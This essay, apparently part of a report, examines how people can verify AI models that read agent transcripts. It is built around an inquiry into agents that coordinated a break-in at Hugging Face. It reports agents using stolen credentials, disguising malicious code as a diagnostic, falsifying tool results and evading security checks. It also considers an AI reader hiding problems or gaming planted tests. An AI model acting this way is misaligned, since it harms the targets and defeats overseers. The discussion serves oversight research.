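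Another error made a database too large. To sort messages by project, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages in each stretch of transcript. This produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, far more than the board had held. The investigators suspect that most of the extra messages are ones that agents tried and failed to post. They still consider the database reasonably representative and use it for the charts of what agents were working on. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then assigned each message to a project. The investigators set up this step at the last minute and didn't get to check what context the model had received for each message.

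The most revealing mistake was in an AI reader's account of an agent that used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project. The agent labeled the code as a temporary diagnostic, apparently to make it look innocent. The reader did not clearly describe the act as malicious and deceptive, which the investigators call substantially misleading. A second AI reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too concerning, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission and, for all the agent knew, the project's owner might have approved it too.

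Both AI readers adopted the text's point of view. The transcript presents the board's approval as a reason to go ahead, and it seems like one unless the reader remembers that the board was a group of agents breaking into a company. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, so the examples and summaries it chose may make the agents look more honest or better coordinated than they were. More reading by the same model doesn't correct this kind of slant, and in this case a second opinion increased it.

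GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, where it ran about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators had seen it cooperate with other agents in work it knew to be off limits, so they could not rule out that it had lied or deliberately misled them in its analysis. They found no specific case of lying, and its mistake about the malicious code could have come from simply going along with what it read. But they weren't confident that they would have caught a lie. A model from another company would at least not have been analyzing the actions of its own copies.

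METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written more useful reports. Changing the instructions during the inquiry made the AI readers somewhat better.

### How the story changed when the records were complete

OpenAI had planned for one two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice because each draft of their report listed gaps in the records as a limitation.

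| Visit | Records | State of the investigators' understanding |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80 transcripts, later about 285; the full message board only late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5 and 6 | The same 285 transcripts and the full board | A better idea of how agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of messages they sent, but not of how sophisticated their coordination was |
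| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 transcripts and the full board | The main organizer, the structure of the joint projects, and the falsified tool results |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. On the second visit, the investigators tested how much this set covered. They drew 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and had an AI agent search the set for the transcripts those messages came from. The agent found three of the 15, and OpenAI found six in a later, more thorough search. OpenAI also traced 25 percent of a larger sample, around 300 messages about the attack, to the set. Allowing for some it had missed, the company estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

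So for two of the three visits, the investigators had records of less than a third of the activity, and the selection wasn't random, because a search for signs of a break-in favors transcripts about the break-in. The projects that led to the break-in had begun two days earlier and involved hundreds of agents, many of which would not have mentioned Hugging Face then. This may be why the investigators discovered the organizer and the structure of the projects so late.

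For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched the test's transcripts from July 7 to 13 for the text that marked a message on the main board, and found 1,196 matches. The investigators had proposed a similar search, and they could understand exactly what it would find and what it would miss.

They then repeated the test with 100 random messages from that week. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the exact point where an agent wrote each one. It found 93. For another six, it identified a likely author in the set but not the exact action, often because that part of the transcript was missing. It couldn't trace the last one.

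Finding one untraced message in 100 gives 95 percent confidence that agents outside the set wrote fewer than about 5 percent of the board's messages. This fits METR's conclusion that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The transcripts in the set contained only a little over 90 percent of that activity, because many of them had small gaps.

This result is much stronger than most of what the AI readers produced, even though an AI reader did the searching. The messages came from a separate record, so the transcripts could fail the test, and the first set did. If the AI agent gave up too early on some messages, the set would look less complete than it was. Only false matches would make it look more complete, and a person can check a match by comparing the two texts.

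The test covers little beyond the main board. Agents also communicated through other channels, including an outside service and files on Hugging Face. The investigators' sweeps suggest that these channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages, but one sweep missed a channel that another found. The copy of the board dates from July 20. By then, agents had gained control of some of the systems that ran the board, so they could have altered it, although the investigators think this unlikely.

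GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts for the investigators on all three visits. By the third, the investigators also had more time and better instructions, but their understanding changed most when they received the missing transcripts. Even if an AI had read the first 285 transcripts without a mistake, it would have had less than a third of the activity to work from.

### What the investigators could vouch for

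The investigators concluded that a similar inquiry without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. They also found that they had to defer substantially to the AI readers, because the records and the analysis were both so hard to interpret that even a sample was difficult to check. They are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

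Some of the investigators' findings depend less on the AI readers than others. Their account of why agents attacked Hugging Face is among the better supported, because the agents wrote down their reasons and the investigators quote some of them. It also corrected a widespread belief. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges that its columnist had been telling readers since July that the agents were after the answers to the test. Agents that wanted to study the scorer might well have broken into the same servers as agents that wanted the answers, so a log of their actions might not have shown which they were after. Because the agents' reasoning was readable, people learned something they would otherwise have missed, even though AI did most of the reading.

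The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on what the classifier counted as taking part. Most of the agents clearly joined in, so the exact number matters little.

Claims about what agents did not do depend most on the AI readers. According to the sweeps, agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. METR says the scans can't rule out much stronger examples, especially if there were only a few. The falsified tool results are a good reason to take this caveat seriously. If the investigators had stopped after the second visit, they could have truthfully reported that a sweep for deception had found no falsified results, but at least 96 transcripts in the later set contained them.

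Readers outside OpenAI must also trust that the public report fairly represents the private one. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, while the public version quotes thirty. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They say it had not, apart from a few marked places. They took no payment, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

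### Whether oversight is falling behind

Greenblatt did most of the transcript analysis. In a post on X, he half-jokingly calls the inquiry a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", the word for low-quality AI output. His main conclusion is that nobody has a good way to understand what large groups of agents are doing or aiming for. He also thinks the problem is getting worse, because agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than AI's usefulness for understanding them.

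The AI readers were about as capable as the agents they were reading about, but Greenblatt found that this didn't make the incident easy to understand. An agent on the message board only had to know enough for its own part of a project. To explain the whole incident, an AI reader has to connect events across hundreds of transcripts. With a context window of a million tokens, it could hold only about 0.03 percent of the 3.9 billion tokens at once. It can send sub-agents to read the rest, but Greenblatt suspects that AI agents have trouble getting useful analysis out of their sub-agents, much as he had trouble getting it out of the agents.

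He lists four things that made this investigation easier than future ones may be:

- The agents reasoned and communicated in natural language.
- There were fewer of them than there will be in later incidents, which might involve teams of agents that run entire companies.
- They weren't generally much more capable than people.
- The investigators had no strong reason to think that the AI readers would try to sabotage their work.

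A single incident can't show that one thing is growing faster than another, and some of the difficulty came from the circumstances. The investigators had six days, for most of which they had only a fraction of the records, without exact times, and they were learning the agents' vocabulary as they went. OpenAI's own staff might find a similar incident much easier to explain, because they could keep complete logs with times, prepare tools in advance and spend months on the analysis. But they would still face the slanted summaries and the unread pages. Better logs also wouldn't help with the changes Greenblatt expects. For example, if agents stopped reasoning in words, they would leave no written account of why they had attacked anyone.

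He thinks the team worked out the overall story and got a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned about the most important topics, such as whether they knew that their behavior was unwanted. But the team reached a decent understanding of several main points only on the last day of the last visit. If OpenAI had not offered that visit, the published account would have left out parts of the story that the investigators now consider key, and readers could not have known they were missing.

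### Replies and later inquiries

Zvi Mowshowitz learned more from the outside report than from OpenAI's own. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), he writes that he read OpenAI's report first and was disappointed that it mostly confirmed what he already knew. He found little in it about how the company had made its decisions. The outside report alarmed him far more than even he had expected. OpenAI had more records and had employed people to investigate for longer, so the reports probably differ more because of what each group chose to write about than because of what it had read.

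Platformer points to the days from July 13 to 19, when agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The investigators didn't examine those days because they came after the period OpenAI had set, and OpenAI has published little about them. The same article quotes Cotra's view that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That view is a forecast about more capable agents, so reading the July transcripts can't confirm it.

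In October, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reported that METR had also begun investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, and Anthropic says its evaluators will have about the same access as employees. But according to the article, the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

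That control also limited a different inquiry at Anthropic in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the hacking investigation. The assessment took 11 weeks, compared with six days on site at OpenAI. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to accept METR's interpretation of material they can't examine.

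## How the AI reader's work can be checked

Another AI can check an AI reader's work by reading the same records, but anyone with reason to doubt the first AI will usually have reason to doubt the second, and the same problem arises with a third. This regress objection seems to leave people to choose between reading everything themselves and trusting some AI without a check.

A chain of AIs checking other AIs can end because checking a claim is often much less work than finding it. If an AI reader goes through 10 million transcripts and reports 90 problems, each with the passage that revealed it, a person can read the 90 passages in a day and judge them without trusting the AI. A check can also end with a program simple enough for people to understand fully, such as an exact text search, or with a random sample that people read themselves. The Hugging Face investigators combined a random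 sample with matches that a person could verify when they traced 100 messages to their authors.

A claim that something happened is usually easier to check than a claim that it didn't. If the AI reader reports that an agent paid invoice 4471 because a website told it to, the sentence where the agent says so in its chain of thought is good evidence. If the AI reader reports that no other agent did this, one counterexample would refute the claim, but a person could read a million harmless passages without proving it. A program can prove that the words "instructed me" appear nowhere in the stored records, but not that no agent followed a planted instruction, because an agent could describe that in other words or not mention it.

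### Quotations linked to their source

Software can easily confirm that a quoted sentence occurs in a transcript, which rules out invented quotations. A person still has to judge whether the sentence supports the claim, and that can depend on the text around it. For example, a quotation of Ben Mehta's approval for renaming the folder would be genuine but misleading, because he later withdrew that approval. A link that opens the transcript at the quoted sentence is better than a copied sentence because the person can read on.

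*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software built around such links. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs developed it. An evaluator defines the activities to look for, and Transect then lays out the agent's run on a timeline. Ordinary programs fill in recorded facts, such as token counts and messages from human operators, while AI judges label what the agent was doing at each point. A reviewer can follow any label back to the part of the transcript it describes.

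Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate their method on a run in which an agent worked on a machine-learning problem and wrote a paper about it. The run produced nearly 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 680 hours to read. An AI judge labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs and marked only two as forming a hypothesis, compared with 56 as reflecting on progress. The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, or the judge may have missed some that came up during other work, because it could give each output only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that a missing label is only weak evidence that the behavior didn't occur. A reviewer can check the two positive labels in minutes, but would have to read the other 578 outputs to find any hypotheses the judge missed.

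The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labeled every output five times and gave the same label each time for 82 percent of them. Its labels are therefore fairly stable, but a model can make the same mistake five times. Transect can also have a verifier model review labels with low confidence or low agreement, plus a random selection of others. By default, the verifier is the same model as the judge and sees the earlier answer, so its agreement adds little independent evidence.

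It is unclear how much Transect helps its users, because Pilditch and colleagues have not measured whether it saves reviewers time, helps them miss fewer findings or improves their decisions. The linked checklists in the Magentic-UI studies give some reason for caution, because they raised people's confidence without helping them catch more wrong answers.

### Planted errors

A company can estimate recall by planting bad records among the real ones and counting how many the AI reader flags. If it plants 100 and the reader flags 90, recall on such records is about 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 82 to 95 percent. If the reader also flagged 90 real problems, the company can divide 90 by 0.9 to estimate that there were 100 in total, so the reader missed about ten. This method works even when real problems are extremely rare, because the company decides how many bad records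 to plant.

The calculation assumes that real problems are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose agents cause 200 problems. Half resemble the planted errors, and the reader flags 90 percent of them. The other half are of a kind nobody anticipated, and the reader flags 20 percent of those. It flags 110 in total. The company divides 110 by 0.9 and concludes that there were about 122 problems and that the reader missed about 12, when it actually missed 90.

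Planted errors will often differ from real ones, because people plant what they already know to look for. The Hugging Face investigators learned about falsified tool results only on their last visit, so planted errors prepared before then would probably not have included any. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) shows how much unfamiliar cases can matter for automated checks that stop dangerous agent actions. A set of fixed rules missed 6 percent of the dangerous actions in test cases that its developers had also used to fill gaps in the rules, but 53 percent in test cases from areas the rules did not target.

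Copying real incidents and changing the details makes planted errors more realistic, but this covers only the kinds of incident that someone has already found. The planted records must also look authentic, or the AI reader may do well just because it recognizes the test.

If the company also plants errors to test its human reviewers, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, a larger share of the records they read will be bad. If the low-prevalence effect applies to transcripts, that should keep reviewers more alert, but their measured catch rate would then hold only as long as the company kept planting errors.

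### Samples of the discarded records

By reading a random sample of the records that the AI reader did not flag, people can find problems that nobody thought to plant. Lawyers call this an elusion test, because it looks for documents that eluded the search. In a lawsuit, each side may have to find the relevant documents among millions of emails. Software helps sort the emails, and people read a random sample of the discarded ones. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that turns out to be relevant.

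Courts and lawyers had to decide whether software that helps find relevant documents was good enough to replace reading everything. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, 2011) compared the two approaches on five search tasks, using emails from the energy company Enron. Teams with software found 77 percent of the relevant documents on average, while people who read everything found 59 percent. Of the documents the software teams selected, 85 percent were relevant, compared with 32 percent for the people who read everything. The software teams had to read only about 2 percent of the documents.

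Manual review of every document is a weaker standard of comparison than one might expect. William Webber reanalyzed the data later that year and found that the manual reviewers varied widely, with the better ones close to the software teams. The comparison may therefore reflect poorly managed review more than the limits of human reviewers. Specialists have also disagreed about how to validate these searches. In 2014, Grossman and Cormack criticized calculating recall from elusion samples because the margin of error can be very large when relevant documents are rare.

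The same difficulty is much worse for agent transcripts. Suppose people read 1,500 of the 10 million records that an AI reader did not flag and find nothing wrong. The rule of three limits the share of bad records among them to about 0.2 percent, so the AI reader could still have missed about 20,000. If it had flagged 90 real problems, its recall, the share of real problems it caught, could be anywhere from less than half a percent to 100 percent.

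A low elusion rate may only mean that problems are rare. If only 100 of the 10 million records were bad, an AI reader that never flagged anything would still have a 98.5 percent chance of passing this test. The test would also take a person about nine months at one hour per record.

The company could get a tighter bound by sampling from records that seem riskier. Suppose it samples 1,500 of the 100,000 unflagged records that came closest to being flagged. If it found no misses in the sample, it could put the upper limit for that group at about 200. The other 9.9 million records would remain untested, and they could easily include problems that the AI reader doesn't recognize at all.

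An elusion test is most informative when it finds a bad record that the AI reader missed. One such record in a sample of 1,500 suggests about 6,700 among 10 million, though the true number could be anywhere from about 170 to 37,000. Staff can also use the missed record to search for similar cases and to make better planted errors.

### A second AI reader

A second AI reader can recover some of the missed records if it reads everything the first one read. (If it reads only the flags, as in the ranking example, it can remove false alarms but can't recover a miss.) Suppose each reader misses a share m of the bad records, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

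P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two readers each miss a share m of the records they should flag, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss a share m² + ρm(1 − m). The first term is the share both would miss if their errors were independent. The second is the extra share both miss because they tend to fail on the same records. If each misses 10 percent, both miss 1 percent when ρ is 0 and 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same records, so the second reader catches nothing the first missed.

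Researchers have measured correlated errors mostly on tasks that are easier to score than transcript reading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

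Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For n judges, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges therefore provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

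Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Models from the same family can be just as similar. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of AI judges to check product data, gives separate figures for judges from the same family and from different families.

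The table applies these correlations to two readers that each miss 10 percent:

| Readers | Correlation | Share that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent readers | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a small open model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
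| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |

The studies counted all kinds of error, and misses on transcripts may be more or less strongly correlated than errors overall. The small open models were right only about 66 percent of the time, so pairing one with a leading model would not give two readers that each miss 10 percent. A weak second reader would probably also raise many false alarms. Even two good readers can nearly double the number of false flags if a flag from either one is enough.

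Yang's test, the closest to reading agents' records, counted the dangerous actions that automated checks missed. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent, and both missed the same 5.2 percent. If their misses had been independent, that overlap would have been 1.1 percent. When one of the judges was combined with fixed rules, the pair missed only 1.3 percent, about what would be expected if their misses were independent. A company may therefore gain more from adding simple rules than from adding another model, at least for problems that rules can describe.

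People may be better second readers than their individual accuracy suggests, because their errors are less alike than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. It is not yet known whether the same is true of reading transcripts.

Until a company has measured the correlation between its own readers, it would be prudent to follow *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which treats checkers from the same model family as highly correlated by default. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, for which someone has to establish the right answers. The company could use planted errors for this and count how many both readers miss.

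### If the reader itself may mislead

These calculations treat an AI reader's mistakes as accidents. A model trying to hide something could choose which records to miss. If it recognized planted errors as tests, it could achieve excellent measured recall by flagging all of them, while passing over the one real case. It could also support every report with genuine quotations but omit the passages that changed their meaning. A second copy of the same model might cover for the first, and the correlation between their honest mistakes would not reveal this.

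Checks that the AI reader can't influence are still useful. People can read a random sample of the original records, as long as ordinary software draws the sample. They can also run an exact text search, as long as the model can't alter the records or the search program. The company can't let the AI reader choose, shorten or explain the evidence used to check its work. This makes checking slow, because people have to do it without the summaries that saved them time.

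### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Mathematicians can take months or years to review one major result, so they could not review all of these quickly. But OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them.

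A Lean proof begins with an exact statement of the theorem and breaks the argument into steps that a program can check against fixed rules. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of an argument, but anyone can search for that word. Quartz (2026) reported that ten proofs OpenAI had released in August contained no "sorry". The check works the same way whether the author is careful, careless or dishonest. The chain of checkers ends with a small program that people can inspect and compare with independently written checkers.

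A proof can even establish that something never occurs in infinitely many cases. For example, one of the manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers, never equals zero in a certain region. Nobody could confirm this by trying values one at a time, but a valid proof would establish it.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the manuscripts' main results had Lean versions, so most did not yet have a formal check. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company's confidence in a proof is a poor substitute for a formal check. Digital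 Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that in February 2026 experts found an error in one of OpenAI's attempts at another set of research problems, an attempt the company had previously been confident in.

Even with a Lean proof, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem the paper claims to prove. If someone translates a definition incorrectly, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Checking the statement and its definitions is still much less work than checking the whole proof.

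Lean also can't establish that a result is new, because that requires checking that no one has already published it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a well-known online list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. The mathematician who ran the list marked a problem "open" if he personally didn't know of a solution.

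People may not understand a proof even if it is valid. In an essay for The Conversation, Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who tried to read one of the October manuscripts, on a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it if he were refereeing it for a journal, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Lee then asked GPT-5.6 Sol about another prominent result and was told it was a serious hallucination. She would need some way to check the AI reader before concluding from that answer that the proof is wrong.

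Lean checks the finished proof and provides no evidence about how the model produced it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. People checking these claims would need records of the agents' work and would face the usual problems of reading them.

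For most questions about agents' records, no program can check the answer as Lean checks a proof. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs can often check software and reveal errors quickly, while legal work requires a qualified person's judgment and long-range plans have no known correct answer to compare them with. A transcript can contain both work that a program can check and work that it can't. In the invoice case, a program could prove that invoice 4471 had no matching purchase order. But to decide whether the agent should have trusted the supplier's website, Dana would have to know what her company had authorized and what a reasonable bookkeeper would do, and nobody has written those standards in a form that a program can check.

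## Whether a person who reads only the AI's account understands the system

Suppose the checks succeed and the AI's account is true. Dana reads that an agent paid invoice 4471 without a purchase order, so she knows that it happened. If the account adds that the agent paid because the supplier's website told customers to pay first, she also knows the reason. She may still not know whether the agent would obey the same instruction in an email. Someone who understood why the agent paid would suspect that it might, because the agent had treated an outsider's text as an order from its employer, and an email can also contain such text.

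Dana can learn that something happened from one true sentence. She may not come to understand the agents however many true sentences she reads, and we need some way to tell whether she does.

### Four tests of understanding

Dana's manager, Ruth, runs the finance department. Every Monday she reads one page, written by an AI, about what the department's agents did the week before. This is the latest one:

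> Agents paid 1,200 invoices, 98 percent of them within five days. They held 31 others for review because no purchase order matched. Late payments fell by a third. Agents paid one supplier twice and recovered the money. No payment exceeded the EUR 2,000 limit.

All of this is true, and invoice 4471 is among the 1,200.

| Test | A question for Ruth | What the page offers her |
|---|---|---|
| Answering new questions | Did agents pay any supplier whose bank details had just changed? | Nothing |
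| Predicting what the system will do | What will an agent do if a supplier's website demands payment before there is an order? | A misleading hint, since agents held 31 such invoices |
| Choosing an effective intervention | How could the company stop payments without an order? | No sign that there are any |
| Disputing the account | What would show that one of these sentences is wrong? | No sources |

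Ruth could fill the gap about bank details with one query to the AI reader, but she would have to think of asking. Someone who knows about payment fraud would ask whatever was on the page, because criminals sometimes pose as suppliers who have changed banks. The page may serve Ruth well if she has spent twenty years in accounts, but a new manager could read it every Monday for a year without thinking to ask about bank details.

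If Ruth always predicts that an agent will handle an invoice correctly, she will be right about nearly all of the 1,200 without understanding anything about the agents. A useful test of her understanding therefore has to include unusual cases, such as the supplier's website, where someone who understood the agents would predict something different.

People can sometimes choose a good intervention without understanding the cause. Payment software that rejected every invoice without an order would have stopped invoice 4471, whatever the agent's reasons. But it wouldn't stop an agent from following a planted instruction to email someone the supplier list. Some other plausible fixes would work less well. Telling agents to check for orders more carefully wouldn't help, because this agent had checked and found none. Lowering the limit to EUR 1,500 would have stopped this payment but would still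 let through a fraudulent one for EUR 1,400.

To dispute the page, Ruth needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI that wrote it. She could compare the payments with the bank's own statement, for example. Outsiders can sometimes do this even in technical fields. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) argues that groups like ACT-UP, an AIDS activist group, can successfully challenge credentialed experts, though probably only with much organization and hard work, and on a narrow range of questions.

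### Relying on someone else's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburetor needs rebuilding. He argues that such beliefs can be rational because a person may have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons, for example because the other person has carried out the necessary inquiry. This holds even if the layperson could never gather, judge or understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig thinks the layperson should then defer, because people who insisted on thinking for themselves about everything would hold crude and untested beliefs.

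According to Hardwig, learning that an expert has evidence for a claim does not strengthen the case for the claim. If Ruth, the auditors and the board all read the same page from the AI reader, the company still has only one reading of the transcripts. He also holds that a chain of people relying on each other must end with someone who has the evidence. Asking one expert about another only lengthens the chain. In Ruth's company, the chain ends with the AI reader. Hardwig was writing about people, and it is debatable whether a model has reasons at all. In practice, Ruth needs grounds other than confident prose for thinking that the AI reader did its inquiry properly, and its measured recall can provide some.

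Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects Hardwig's claim that a layperson in this position has no evidence for the claim itself, but accepts that experts depend on one another. The earlier example of AI flags supports Almassi. A flag greatly raised the chance that a transcript was bad, so it is evidence about the transcript in the ordinary statistical sense, even for someone who never opens it. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, likewise proposes a way for trust to ground both justified belief and knowledge.

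So Ruth can probably know things from the page, but understanding is harder to get this way. The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities: following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but different case. Hills writes about ethics, where someone could learn from a trusted friend that eating meat is wrong, and even why, yet be unable to apply the reason to anything else. Testimony is usually a poor way to pass on such abilities, even though it passes on facts well. Shevchenko's *On epistemic dependence* (2024) lists a possible gap between knowledge and understanding among the drawbacks of accepting Hardwig's thesis uncritically.

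Ruth's first three tests measure roughly the abilities that Hills describes. Hills's account also allows understanding to start from a summary. If Ruth learned about invoice 4471, guessed what else would set off the same behavior, and then looked for cases, she would be turning a fact into an ability, but the page she received gives her nothing to start from.

Writing about computer simulations in 2009, Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is right. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The records in the earlier example would take a hundred working years to read, more than twice the length of most careers. If every token mattered, they would be essentially opaque to any one person, even though they are in English. A team could divide the reading, but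 then no member would know all the steps.

Most tokens presumably don't matter, and the ones that do might fit in a short book, but Ruth would need someone to tell her which ones they are.

### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians faced a version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem. The theorem states that any map can be colored with four colors so that no two countries with a common border share a color. Appel and Haken acknowledged that the computations made the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally considered acceptable.

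Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning look it over from beginning to end and check it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-color proof. Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars, including a genius named Simon, whose results always hold up when others check them. Later Simon announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone to check, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. People have better grounds for trusting the computer, but those grounds come from engineering and experience, so accepting the theorem means letting a kind of experimental evidence into mathematics.

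Some mathematicians had more personal reasons for believing the proof. Richard Lipton, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that he tended to believe it, though he had no first-hand knowledge of it. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming. He also liked that Haken usually gave earlier mathematicians most of the credit, and thought that "someone like that deserves to be right." This is an everyday example of Hardwig's chain of reasons. It has no equivalent for an AI reader, whose modesty may be a product of its training.

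A theorem can also be certain and still puzzling. Two decades after the four-color theorem was first proved, and despite a newer proof, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". A mapmaker can still use the theorem, because the job only requires knowing that four colors suffice. Ruth is in the same position when she only has to report how many invoices the department paid. But if she has to decide what the agents may do next year, she needs to know why they behave as they do.

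The comparison is too favorable to the AI reader in one respect. Appel and Haken's computer applied a written procedure to each case, so anyone who understood the procedure knew what had happened in all of them. An AI reader judges each transcript afresh, so Ruth can't tell from its instructions how it applied them to invoice 4471.

### What people learn from AI summaries

The largest set of experiments on this question supports the worry that people learn less when an AI has already combined the sources. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In one, described in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, learned about it from either Google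 or ChatGPT, and then wrote the friend some advice. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and wrote shorter advice that varied less from person to person.

The two groups could have found different facts, so in another experiment, with 1,979 participants, Melumad and Yun gave everyone the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The difference remained, and it also remained when the summaries came with live web links. In a further experiment, 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from found the AI-based advice less helpful and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

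These results all point in the same direction, but with so many participants even small differences would show up. Hedrih notes that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to research further. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) objects that the experiments relied on people's own ratings of their learning and treated learning as a single thing. People can misjudge how much they have learned. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement than before but did worse on tests than a control group. The written advice is better evidence than the ratings, though short advice to a friend may still come from someone who understands gardening well.

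*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) measured learning without relying on self-ratings and found no difference between using a search engine and using a chatbot. In the study, 194 people used one or the other to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear uniforms. Participants listed arguments before and after, then explained their own position. GPT-5 mini did most of the scoring, and a researcher checked samples of it.

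| Average result | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
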